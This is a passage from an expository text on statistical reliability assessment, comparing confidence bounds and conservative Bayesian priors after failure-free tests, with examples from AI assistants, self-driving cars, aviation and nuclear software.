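The best argument for Jeffreys' bound after a clean test is that a bound should be penalized according to how far it falls below the true failure rate. Both Jeffreys' bound and the exact bound are too low for any assistant with a failure rate above 0.0003. For rates between 0.000192 and 0.0003, only Jeffreys' bound is too low, by a factor of less than 1.6. A developer who would make the same decision at either figure loses little by using the lower one.

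Thulin calculates, however, that the two-sided exact interval is only about 1/n wider than Jeffreys' on average, and this difference barely depends on the failure rate or the confidence level. For a rate near 1/2 and 10,000 trials, it adds about half a percent to the width. After a clean test, the one-sided bounds differ by about the same amount, 1.08/n, but this is more than half of Jeffreys' bound. The developer would need about 5,600 more clean demands to bring the exact bound down to Jeffreys' 0.000192. Thulin adds that some regulators insist on exact methods.

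Brown and colleagues prefer average coverage, but in their modified Jeffreys interval they recommend the exact Clopper-Pearson upper limit after zero failures, the result that matters most here. This change removes the deepest dip in the coverage of Jeffreys' interval. With 30 trials, it raises the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval from 0.080 to 0.116.

### Which priors cope with arbitrarily rare failures

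Coverage measures whether a bound lies on the correct side. A developer may also want an estimate whose error is small relative to the failure rate. *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events* (Fudenberg, He and Imhof, 2017) proves that a broad class of priors can guarantee this if the test is long enough.

The prior's density must be continuous and positive between 0 and 1 and, near each endpoint, behave like a power of the distance to it. All proper Beta priors qualify. Then for any tolerance ε there is a number N, the same for every failure rate p, such that the posterior mean is within a fraction ε of p with probability at least 1 − ε whenever the expected number of failures, np, is at least N. Earlier results required an expected number of failures that grew without limit as p approached 0.

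The required number of expected failures, N, can be large. Fudenberg and colleagues show that N = 2/ε³ is enough for the uniform prior. For an estimate within 10% of the truth with 90% probability, that is 2,000 expected failures, although a normal approximation suggests that about 270 would do for rare failures. An assistant that fails 270 times per test on average would almost never get through a test without failing, so the guarantee applies to assistants that the developer has already seen fail many times.

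Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the requirement on np is the weakest possible for these priors, so no analysis can extend the result much further. With the uniform prior and 10,000 demands, for example, the posterior mean is never below 1/10,002. If the true rate is one in a million, the estimate is at least 99 times too high in every test.

N also grows with the number of imaginary demands the prior is equivalent to. The least favourable prior for squared error, Beta(√n/2, √n/2), is equivalent to √n imaginary demands. This number increases with the test length n, so no fixed N works for the minimax estimate.

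Some priors give estimates far above the exact bound, even after many clean demands. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a density proportional to e^(−1/p), which has almost no weight near 0. After 10,000 clean demands, the posterior mean under this prior is about 0.01, more than 30 times the exact 95% bound. The mean would fall to 0.0001 only after about 100 million clean demands, compared with about 10,000 under the uniform prior.

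An estimate that is far too high can lead to a dangerous choice. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine a physician who must choose between a routine operation and a new drug, each of which occasionally causes a life-threatening complication. If her prior for the operation is of the e^(−1/p) kind and her prior for the drug is an ordinary one, she can overestimate the operation's risk so badly that she chooses the drug when the operation is safer.

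### Retesting until the assistant passes

The 95% guarantee covers one test that the developer will report whatever the result. Suppose instead that the developer runs 10,000 fresh demands, finds a failure, discards the results and tries again with the same assistant. At a failure rate equal to the bound of 0.0003, each attempt has a 5% chance of being clean. The chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is

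1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

With 20 attempts it is 64%. The same calculation applies if the developer trains ten versions of the assistant, all with this failure rate, and releases one that passes. The reported bound will mislead if nobody mentions the other runs, even if every run was conducted honestly and every calculation is correct.

One remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and the bound after a clean run rises from 3.0/n to 5.3/n. A developer who does not want to fix the number can allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half as much for each attempt after that. The total never exceeds 5%, but the bound after a clean run on the tenth attempt is then about 9.9/n.

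A Bayesian assessor who sees all the results needs no such correction for repeated tests of one assistant, because the posterior already includes the earlier failures and doesn't depend on why testing stopped. An assessor who sees only the final run and assumes it was the only one is misled as badly as anyone else. If the developer was willing to keep testing indefinitely, a clean run was certain to occur eventually at any failure rate below 1, so learning that one occurred provides no evidence about the rate.

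### How much testing a bound costs

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3/p demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of failures in deployment is at most one, the developer therefore needs a failure-free test about three times as long as the deployment, which is about three million demands for the assistant.

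In safety-critical engineering, the testing time required soon becomes impossibly long. Littlewood and Strigini discuss an aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Demonstrating it would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure along the way would increase the total to 4.7 billion hours.

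Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian terms. Under a uniform prior, a system that has survived n demands has only about an even chance of surviving another n. For the assistant, the chance of surviving a million demands is about 1%. Very high confidence that a system will survive many more demands has to come from either a very long test or the prior.

Butler and Finelli considered two ways to avoid so much testing and rejected both. One was to extrapolate from the trend in failures as programmers find and fix faults, but Butler and Finelli found that this still required excessive testing. The other was to run several separately written programs and rely on them not to fail together. If their failures were independent, three programs that each failed once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a billion. But confirming independence at that level would take as much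 testing as confirming the failure rate directly.

The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, treated each mile as an independent trial with a constant failure rate. Its benchmark was the rate for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than people, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. Zhao and colleagues mention developers who want a car 100 or 1,000 times safer, and showing that would take 27.5 billion or 275 billion miles without a death. In 2020 they put Waymo's total on public roads at just over 20 million miles. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would have been about 14 times the human rate. Zhao and colleagues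 use prior knowledge about the car's design to reduce the miles needed in some cases.

An AI assistant is much cheaper to test than an aircraft or a car, because a developer can run millions of demands on computers if there is a reliable way to judge the answers. But its use grows just as easily. If all 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's simulated deployments had been independent, failure-free demands on a single model, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.3 per million. At a billion demands a day, that bound still allows about 2,300 failures daily.

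## Whether a pessimistic prior gives a worst-case guarantee

Testing alone can rarely establish the very low failure rates that developers want, so much of the confidence has to come from a prior. Critics may then object that the assessor has simply assumed the system is safe. A natural defence is to choose a prior that makes the system look worse than it probably is. The argument for doing so has three steps:

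1. The prior overstates the danger.
2. Updating on the test results preserves the overstatement.
3. The posterior therefore overstates the danger too, so the developer can safely rely on it.

The argument sounds plausible partly because some pessimistic priors do come with worst-case guarantees. The least favourable prior leads to the minimax rule, and Beta(1, 0) reproduces the exact confidence bound. But both guarantees apply before the test results are known and limit how badly or how often a procedure errs, whereas step 3 is about one assistant that has already passed the test.

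Step 2 is true in the simplest case, where the assistant's failure rate has only two possible values, say 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. After the clean test, an assessor who started with even odds expects 5.3 failures in deployment, and one who started with odds of nine to one on the worse rate expects 9.0. By Bayes' theorem, any test result multiplies both assessors' odds by the same number, so the second assessor remains more pessimistic. With three or more possible rates, the assessor who starts out more pessimistic can end up less pessimistic than the other.

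### Passing the test and then failing

Consider the chance that an assistant passes n test demands and then fails on the very next one. For an assistant with failure rate p, this is

p(1 − p)ⁿ.

At a low rate the assistant usually passes but seldom fails on the next demand, and at a high rate it seldom passes. The product is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is very nearly

1/(e(n + 1)),

with e ≈ 2.718. For 10,000 demands this is about 0.000037. Multiplied by the million demands of deployment, it gives the earlier worst case of about 37 failures for a developer who deploys only after a clean test.

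The bound is so small because an assistant that passes n demands and fails the next has failed exactly once in n + 1 demands, on the last one. A single failure is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places, so the chance of passing n demands and then failing is the chance of exactly one failure, which never exceeds about 37%, divided by n + 1.

The bound holds for every failure rate, so it also holds for every prior. Under a prior, the chance of passing and then failing is the average of p(1 − p)ⁿ over the possible rates, and an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. A pessimistic prior adds nothing to this guarantee, because even a very optimistic prior satisfies the same bound.

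Once the assistant has passed, the developer needs a different number, the chance of a failure *given* the pass. Salako and Zhao write posterior probabilities of this kind as a ratio, with the probability of the claim and a clean test together on top and the probability of a clean test underneath. For a failure on the next demand, the ratio is

(average of p(1 − p)ⁿ) / (average of (1 − p)ⁿ),

with both averages taken over the prior.

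If the prior is unrestricted, this ratio can be as close to 1 as we like. For example, if the prior puts all its weight on a failure rate of 1/2, the chance of passing 10,000 demands is less than 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. The chance of passing them and then failing the next one is half as large, so the ratio is 1/2. If all the weight is on 0.99, the ratio is 0.99.

The two quantities behave differently because only the chance of passing and then failing is linear in the prior. If an assessor mixes two priors in equal parts, the resulting chance is halfway between the original two. Putting weight on a terrible failure rate adds almost nothing to this chance, because an assistant that bad hardly ever passes. In the ratio, the denominator shrinks along with the numerator, so the rarity of a pass does not keep the ratio small.

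Under the uniform prior, the chance of a clean test is one in 10,001, and the chance of a clean test followed by a failure is about one in 100 million. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of a failure given a clean test, which is one in 10,002. This is nearly three times the bound of 0.000037, but it doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to the chance of a clean test followed by a failure and not to the ratio.

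The pre-test guarantee would be useful to a regulator who tests many assistants. However good or bad the assistants are, on average at most about 37 in a million will pass 10,000 demands and then fail on their first demand in use. But the regulator still doesn't know how good the passing assistants are, since all of them could be bad.

### The same guarantee over a longer deployment

The figure of 0.000037 covers a single demand after the test. Over m demands, the chance of passing the test and then failing at least once is

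(1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ).

If the deployment is r times as long as the test, the largest value this can take is

r / (r + 1)^(1 + 1/r).

For r = 1 this is exactly 1/4. The worst assistant in that case has a 50% chance of getting through any given run of 10,000 demands without failing, so it passes half the time and then fails in half of those cases.

| Demands in deployment | Worst failure rate | Chance of passing at that rate | Chance of passing, then failing at least once |
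|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 36.8% | 0.0037% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 100,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.7% | 71.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The worst failure rate is the one that makes an assistant most likely to pass the test and then fail in deployment, and it falls as the deployment grows. For a deployment of a million demands, it is about five failures per million. An assistant with that rate passes the test almost every time and then almost certainly fails at least once in deployment, so the guarantee is nearly useless to a developer who cannot tolerate even one failure. To keep the chance of passing and then failing below 5% for every possible failure rate, the developer would have to limit the deployment to about 1,450 demands, roughly a seventh of the length of the test.

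The bound on the expected number of failures is still informative here, since 37 failures in a million demands is far fewer than a million. A developer who can repair the damage from each failure might accept that bound. But like the chances in the table, it is only a pre-test guarantee.

### Gloomier priors that give more confidence

The discussion above shows only that the posterior has no worst-case limit, not that a pessimistic prior leads to an optimistic posterior. A small example shows that making a prior more pessimistic can make the posterior more optimistic.

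Suppose an assessor wants to know how confident to be that the assistant's failure rate is at most 10⁻³. The assessor assigns a 10% probability to a rate of 10⁻⁵ and the other 90% to a single bad rate above 10⁻³. Before the test, the assessor's confidence is 10%, whatever the bad rate is. The table shows the confidence after 1,000 demands without a failure.

| Bad rate, with 90% of the prior | Expected failure rate before the test | Confidence in 10⁻³ or better after 1,000 clean demands |
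|---|---|---|
| just above 0.001 | 0.0009 | 23% |
| 0.002 | 0.0018 | 45% |
| 0.005 | 0.0045 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 99.96% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100% |

Each row starts from a more pessimistic prior than the row above it, yet ends with more confidence. In the last row, the assessor thinks it 90% likely that the assistant fails every time. A single clean demand rules this out and leaves only the failure rate of 10⁻⁵. The assessor in the top row worries about a much lower failure rate, but 1,000 clean demands are weak evidence against it, because an assistant with that rate would produce them 37% of the time. This assessor needs about 5,200 clean demands to reach 95% confidence.

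After the full test of 10,000 demands without a failure, the same problem remains at a lower failure rate. The assessor's confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁴ or better is 21% if the 90% lies just above 10⁻⁴, but above 99.9% if it lies at 10⁻³.

Smooth priors can behave in much the same way as a prior that puts 90% on an assistant that always fails, which a defender of the argument might say no sensible assessor would hold. Before the test, the expected failure rate is 98% under Beta(1/2, 0.01) and 50% under the uniform prior. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the more pessimistic Beta prior gives an expected rate of 0.00005, half the 0.0001 expected under the uniform prior.

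A prior's average failure rate depends mostly on the weight it gives to high rates, which a long clean test rules out. After such a test, the average depends on how the prior distributes its weight among rates too low for the test to detect. A cautious assessor therefore has to be pessimistic in weighting rates of around one in 10,000 and below, where pessimism is much harder to notice than a large weight on high failure rates.

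### A prior that is worst for one question only

In the table above, the least reassuring bad rate was the one just above the limit the assessor asked about. With a different limit, a different bad rate would have been the least reassuring. Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is worst for every question, and that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one question to answer another will err toward "unjustified optimism".

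In their example, an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a self-driving car causes at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. Many priors fit this belief. The assessor might ask how confident to be that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, or what death rate to expect. After a test without deaths, the worst prior for either question puts 90% of its weight on the rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10% on one higher rate. That higher rate is just above the human rate for the question about confidence, but for the expected death rate it is, with these figures, slightly more than one death in the distance driven so far.

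Zhao and colleagues plot the result of swapping the two priors, and both swaps give answers that are too reassuring. The table applies their formulas to the same car.

| Miles without a death | Confidence the car matches humans: worst prior | Same question: wrong prior | Expected deaths per billion miles: worst prior | Same question: wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90.1% | 96.2% | 39 | 1.2 |
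| 69 million | 95.0% | 96.2% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 275 million | 99.4% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Human drivers cause about 11 deaths per billion miles. After a million miles, the assessor's single belief is consistent with the car having an expected death rate more than three times the human one, but the wrong prior puts it at about a ninth of the human rate. After 275 million miles, the wrong prior for the confidence question has all its weight on rates lower than the human one, so it gives a confidence of 100%, which the evidence doesn't support. The two priors coincide only at about 96 million miles, where their higher rates are equal.

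The errors always go in the same direction because the worst prior for a question gives the least reassuring answer of all the priors that fit the assessor's beliefs.

The length of the deployment also changes which prior is worst. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the least reassuring prior for the chance that a system survives a given number of future demands. In one of its cases, an assessor gives some probability to the system never failing and has no other beliefs about the failure rate. If that probability is 90% for the assistant, then given its clean test, the worst prior for the next demand puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴, while the worst prior for the next million demands puts it on a rate of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

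For the longer deployment, then, the cautious choice is to worry about a *better* assistant, one that would very probably pass the test and still fail in use. An assessor who kept the prior that was worst for the next demand would put the chance of at least one failure in deployment at 3.8%, but the worst prior for that question puts it at 9.5%.

Salako and Muhammad call conservatism "relative, not absolute", because it depends on the observed results, the beliefs the assessor can justify, the statistical model and the claim. They also cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about a system that fails during a supposedly failure-free test. After the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the earlier successes and restart the test.

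In one of their examples, an assessor with a uniform prior wants about 99% confidence that the system will survive its next 46 demands. That takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs and stays on the record, the total rises to 9,229. If the developer instead starts again after the failure, the total is at most 9,204, which happens when the failure comes on the last demand of the first attempt. The gap is much larger when the failure comes early. If it comes on the 100th demand, starting again takes 4,702 demands in all, about half as many as keeping the record.

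### When pessimism survives the update

Step 2 of the argument becomes true if "gloomier" is defined strictly enough. The usual definition in statistics, *stochastic dominance*, is too weak. One prior dominates another if, for every threshold, it assigns at least as much probability to failure rates above that threshold. The prior with 90% on a rate of 1 dominates the one with 90% just above 10⁻³, but we have seen that a clean test reverses their order.

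Bad news can also cause a reversal. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), a textbook on decisions under uncertainty, gives an example with three states, which we can treat as three grades of system: safe, middling and bad. One prior gives each grade a probability of 1/3. A second gives 0 to safe, 2/3 to middling and 1/3 to bad, so it dominates the first. Suppose the assessor then observes something that a safe system never produces and the other two produce equally often. Under the first prior, the probability that the system is bad rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Under the second, it stays at 1/3, because the observation only rules out a safe system, which already had probability 0.

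The stricter condition is the *likelihood-ratio order*, which holds if the ratio of the gloomier prior's density to the milder prior's density never falls as the failure rate rises. For any two failure rates, the gloomier prior must give the worse one at least as much weight, relative to the better one, as the milder prior does. Putting more weight above each threshold does not guarantee this.

The proof that this order survives updating is short. Let a(p) and b(p) be the two prior densities and L(p) the chance that a system with failure rate p would produce the observed results. The posterior densities are proportional to a(p)L(p) and b(p)L(p), so their ratio is

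a(p)L(p) / b(p)L(p) = a(p)/b(p),

apart from a constant factor. The test results cancel. If the ratio never fell before the test, it never falls afterwards, whatever the test showed.

Likelihood-ratio order also implies stochastic dominance. Both densities have a total weight of 1, so a ratio that never falls must be at most 1 up to some failure rate and at least 1 beyond it. The more pessimistic distribution therefore has less weight below that rate and more above it. In the example with 90% on a rate of 1, the ratio to the prior in the top row of the table is 1 at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, 0 just above 10⁻³, and infinite at 1. Because the ratio falls from 1 to 0, the two priors are not in likelihood-ratio order, and a reversal is not ruled out.

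No condition weaker than likelihood-ratio order would be enough in general. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) explains that two distributions are in likelihood-ratio order exactly when one stochastically dominates the other after conditioning on every event.

For Beta priors, the condition is easy to check because each prior adds an imaginary test record. One Beta prior is above another in likelihood-ratio order if it has at least as many imaginary failures and no more imaginary successes. Beta(1, 0) is above both the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and Jeffreys' prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), so its posterior is at least as pessimistic as theirs after every test with at least one success.

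Although Beta(50, 50) is the least favourable prior for squared error in Wald's sense, it is not more pessimistic than the uniform prior on every test result. It has more imaginary failures than the uniform prior and also more imaginary successes. Its estimate of the failure rate is therefore much higher after 10,000 clean demands but lower after 10,000 failures, about 0.995 instead of 0.9999.

### Building a pessimistic prior that stays pessimistic

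An assessor can construct a prior that meets the stricter condition. *New Classes of Priors Based on Stochastic Orders and Distortion Functions* (Arias-Nicolás, Ruggeri and Suárez-Llorens, 2016) starts from a prior the assessor finds reasonable and reshapes its cumulative probabilities. One method raises each cumulative probability to a power α greater than 1, which shifts weight toward higher failure rates. When α is 2 or 3, the new prior is the distribution of the highest failure rate among that many systems drawn independently from the original prior.

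This always produces a prior above the original in likelihood-ratio order. If the assessor starts from the uniform prior and takes α = 1.2, no cumulative probability changes by more than 6.7 percentage points. After the assistant's clean test, the expected failure rate is about 0.00012 instead of 0.0001. With α = 2 it is about 0.0002.

Arias-Nicolás and colleagues also construct a prior below the original in the same way, and then consider every prior between the two in likelihood-ratio order. They show that the posterior from each of these priors lies between the posteriors from the two end points. The assessor can therefore update only the most pessimistic prior, because no other prior in the range would give a more pessimistic posterior.

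That remains true for every question whose answer gets worse as the failure rate rises, including the expected failure rate, the probability that the rate exceeds a given limit and the chance of at least one failure in deployment. The warning from Zhao and colleagues that no prior is worst for every question applies to a different set of priors. Their assessor had a single belief about the car, and the set of priors that fit it has no member above all the others in likelihood-ratio order. An assessor who can justify a range with such a member can use that one prior for every question of this kind, but must justify far more detailed beliefs to do so.

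A prior can also be pessimistic in this strict sense and still be useless. Arias-Nicolás and colleagues describe another method, which discards the lower part of the original prior. If the assessor starts from the uniform prior and discards the best tenth, only failure rates above 0.1 remain. The posterior then stays above 0.1 however many demands the assistant handles without failure, so the developer would learn nothing useful from a test of any length.

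### Pessimistic compared with what

Likelihood-ratio order compares one prior with another, not with the true failure rate. Suppose a developer's prior is Beta(1, 10⁸), which is like having already seen one failure in about 100 million demands. A cautious assessor raises the number of imaginary failures from one to ten. The new prior is above the old one in likelihood-ratio order, so it stays more pessimistic whatever happens in the test. After the clean test, the assessor expects about 0.1 failures over the million demands of deployment. But an assistant with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would usually pass the same test and then fail about ten times in deployment. The assessor's figure is ten times higher than the developer's but still a hundred times too low for that assistant.

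The comparison is more useful when the milder prior describes a real population. Suppose that half of the assistants a developer builds have a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and half have a rate of 10⁻⁶. Those that pass the test will average 5.3 failures each in deployment. The assessor who started with odds of nine to one on the worse rate predicts 9.0, which leaves a margin for error. That prediction is safe as an average over the assistants that pass, but it is too low for each assistant with the worse rate, which will have about ten failures. The pessimistic prior therefore gives an average-case guarantee with a margin, and this guarantee depends on the population being no worse, in likelihood-ratio order, than the assessor's prior.

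To get a worst-case guarantee this way, the assessor would need a prior above the true failure rate. We can treat a known failure rate as a prior with all its weight at one point. Another prior is above it in likelihood-ratio order only if it gives no weight to lower rates. If it gives them any weight, a long enough clean test will move nearly all of the posterior below the true rate. A system with that failure rate would seldom pass so long a test, but that protection comes from the pre-test guarantee and would be the same for an optimistic assessor.

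The true failure rate could be anything up to 1, so a prior that is certain not to understate it must put all its weight on 1. That prior gives a test with no failures zero probability, so Bayes' theorem gives no posterior if the system passes such a test.

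## Worst-case answers over a limited set of priors

A developer who cannot justify a complete prior can take the worst case over all priors that fit a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the assistant's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵. This is a compromise between the Bayesian approach, which uses one prior, and the minimax approach, which in effect allows every prior.

One such compromise is the *gamma-minimax* rule, named after the Greek letter for the set of priors, which minimizes the largest Bayes risk over that set. It is the Bayes rule when the set contains a single prior, and the minimax rule when the set contains every prior, because some prior then puts all its weight on whichever failure rate is worst for the rule.

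Suppose again that the developer deploys only after a clean test and counts the failures over a million demands. Before the test, the expected number of failures is at most about 37 if the prior is unrestricted. If 90% of the prior's weight has to lie on rates up to 10⁻⁵, the maximum is about 12, which is 90% of roughly 9 failures plus 10% of 37. Once the assistant has passed, the developer can instead find the highest posterior expectation among these restricted priors, which is about 14 failures. Unrestricted priors give no useful limit after the test. Salako and Muhammad describe this posterior calculation as a *conditional* form of gamma-minimax reasoning, in which the assessor accepts the system only if the worst posterior answer is good enough.

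*Robust Bayesian analysis* uses both ends of the range. Here the posterior expectation could be anything from almost 0 to 14 failures, and the developer can see from such a wide range that the answer depends on beliefs nobody has justified. In Peter Walley's theory of *imprecise probabilities*, the range itself represents what the assessor believes. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the unfavourable end.

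### The lowest confidence after a clean test

Conservative Bayesian inference grew partly out of a problem in licensing Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In the early 1990s, the software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to have a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall an argument from the time that 10⁻³ was cautious enough to treat as the true rate, because people were fairly confident in 10⁻⁴.

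They found that an assessor who relies on prior belief alone needs very high confidence to make this argument. Let x be the assessor's probability that the failure rate is above y. Under the worst prior, the system fails every time with probability x and otherwise fails at exactly the rate y, so the expected failure rate is x + y − xy. To treat 10⁻³ as the true rate, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴. However, even a short test without a failure helps a lot. For an assessor who is 99% confident that the rate is at most 0.0005, the worst-case expected rate is 0.0105 before testing but only 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure, because a system that fails often would be unlikely to pass them all.

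Zhao and colleagues solve the corresponding problem for confidence in a limit. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let b be a higher limit that the system has to meet. After n clean demands, the posterior confidence that the rate is at most b is

A / (A + B),

where A is the prior chance that the system has a rate of at most b and passes the test, and B is the prior chance that it has a higher rate and passes. The worst prior makes A as small and B as large as the assessor's belief allows.

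The belief fixes a weight of θ at or below ε. The chance of passing falls as the failure rate rises, so this weight adds least to A when all of it sits at exactly ε. The remaining weight, 1 − θ, can go anywhere above ε. Between ε and b it would add to A and make the system look better. Above b it adds to B, and it adds most just above b, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. The lowest posterior confidence is therefore

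θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The formula is easier to use as odds. A clean test multiplies the assessor's starting odds, θ/(1 − θ), by about e^(n(b − ε)). Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the assistant's rate is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to know how confident to be that it is at most 10⁻⁴. The 10,000 clean demands multiply the odds by about 2.5, from 9 to 1 to about 22 to 1, or 95.7% confidence.

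Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to the self-driving car whose makers aim for a death rate a hundredth of the human one. They want 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor starts with θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to rise by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. With θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

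The confidence bound in the RAND study required 275 million miles. The conservative Bayesian method therefore requires less driving than the classical one if the assessor is initially more than about 50% confident that the vehicles meet their makers' goal, and more driving otherwise.

### No support below the stated limit

If the developer's only belief is 90% confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁵, no failure-free test can support a claim of 10⁻⁶. One prior that fits this belief puts 90% of its weight at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the rest at higher rates. It gives no weight to rates of 10⁻⁶ or less, and Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability of zero. A billion failure-free demands would be almost impossible at a rate of 10⁻⁵, but even less likely at the higher rates. Since every rate with weight under this prior is at least 10⁻⁵, the worst-case expected number of failures over a million demands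 can never fall below 10.

Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too cautious to describe a real expert, who would surely lower the estimate after enough successes. The developer can lower the floor by adding a second belief. If the developer is also 1% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷, about 8.3 million demands without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁶. But the developer would have to defend that 1%, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution. They think experts would be more comfortable judging whether a simple system might have no faults.

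### Several beliefs and a single failure

Salako and Muhammad solve the problem for an assessor who can give probabilities for any number of ranges of failure rates and wants to know the probability that the system survives its next m demands. They show that, for any prior, one can move all the probability in each range to a single well-chosen rate in that range without changing the probability of survival. To find the worst prior, they then need to search over only one rate per range, instead of infinitely many distributions.

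After a test with no failures, one failure rate weakens the claim most. It is low enough for a system to pass the test and high enough for the system to fail later. The worst prior puts the weight in each range as close to this rate as possible. The weight goes at the upper end of lower ranges, at the lower end of higher ranges, and exactly at the rate in the range that contains it. The assessor can find the rate by guessing the answer, moving the weights, recalculating and repeating. This procedure quickly converged on the solution in every case Salako and Muhammad checked.

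Salako and Muhammad use the result to re-examine Littlewood and Wright's 1997 test plan, in which a uniform prior and 4,602 clean demands give 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will also be clean, about 90% for the next 500, and 82% for the next 1,000. They keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: up to 10⁻⁶, from there to a second cut-off between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and above that cut-off. Depending on the cut-off and the claim, the test then needs between 39,294 and 51,882 clean demands, about nine to eleven times as many.

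The difference comes from the shape of the uniform prior within the top range. It spreads the weight there evenly up to 1, so a few hundred demands without a failure rule out nearly all of it. For the claim about 46 demands, with the cut-off at 10⁻⁴, the worst prior puts 99.99% of the weight at a rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is just high enough to miss the target and much harder for a test to rule out. An assessor who chose the uniform prior because it seemed neutral would be relying heavily on its shape in the top range, which no evidence supports.

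A failure during the test changes the worst prior completely. The weight in the lowest range now goes to a rate of exactly 0, because a perfect system could not have produced the failure, so the assessor's most favourable belief drops out. The next range then limits what later successes can achieve. If its upper end is y₂, the worst-case chance of surviving m demands can never rise above

(1 − y₂)ᵐ.

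For the claim about 46 demands, y₂ must be no more than about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the assessor's second range extends any higher, no number of successes after one failure can support the claim. If the assessor has stated only two ranges, y₂ is 1 and the limit is 0. So after one failure, a developer whose only belief is 90% confidence in 10⁻⁵ could not claim any chance that the assistant will handle even one more demand.

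Salako and Muhammad argue that this result is not too conservative, because it follows from how little the assessor was able to justify. To avoid it, the assessor needs strong evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect. This requirement would be hard to meet for the assistant, since a 95% chance of surviving a million demands after a test with one failure would require y₂ to be about 5 × 10⁻⁸ or less.

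Zhao and colleagues avoid the zero by assuming that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines also fail. One death still greatly increases the number of miles required. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, starting from θ = 0.9, the car must drive about 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.88 billion if there is one. Under a uniform prior, one death raises the total only from about 730 million to 1.15 billion.

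### Systems that may have no faults

Software can be correct, in which case it will never fail, however long people use it. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) use this possibility in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* to bound the chance of failure. If an assessor gives probability P₀ to a system having no safety-relevant faults, then even before any testing, the probability that it runs without a safety-relevant failure is at least P₀ for a deployment of any length.

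A clean test improves on this. The worst prior puts the remaining weight, 1 − P₀, on a single failure rate q, and the chance of surviving m demands after n clean ones is

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ].

As before, the worst rate is one at which a faulty system can pass the test and fail later. Suppose the deployment is as long as the test and P₀ is 0.9. With u = (1 − q)ⁿ, the expression becomes (9 + u²)/(9 + u), which is smallest when u is about 0.487. The faulty system then has roughly an even chance of passing the test and, if it passes, roughly an even chance of failing in deployment. The worst-case chance of survival is 97.4%.

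| Demands in deployment, after 10,000 clean ones | P₀ = 0.5 | P₀ = 0.9 | P₀ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 10,000 | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

If the deployment is much longer than the test, the chance of survival falls back towards P₀. The clean test then adds almost nothing to the guarantee, which depends on whether P₀ was right.

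Strigini and Povyakalo warn against replacing the worst case with a uniform prior on the failure rate of faulty systems. This prior looks pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average. But with P₀ = 0.9 and a deployment as long as the test, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.0006% under the uniform prior and 2.6% in the worst case, more than 4,000 times higher.

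A single failure reduces the probability of no faults to zero, which invalidates the whole argument. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers who see a supposedly faultless product fail normally take it out of service and look for the cause.

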